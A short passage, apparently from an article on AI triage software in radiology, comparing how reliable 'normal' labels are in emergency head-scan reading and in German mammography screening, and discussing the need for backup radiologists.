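A normal label would be much riskier in an emergency department. In the head scan example, one in 86 unflagged scans has a bleed, whereas German radiologists found cancer in one in 5,800 examinations tagged normal. Even allowing for cancers not yet found, the German label is far more reliable. Most women in PRAIM's AI group also had a second radiologist who wasn't using Vara's viewer and could catch what the first one missed.

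A radiologist reading alone at night has no such backup, and no conference to reject half of the alerts they accept. If they wrongly accept an alert about a bleed, doctors may withhold a drug that the patient needs. A hospital could have a second radiologist check the scans on which the first one and the software disagree, but only if one is available within minutes.
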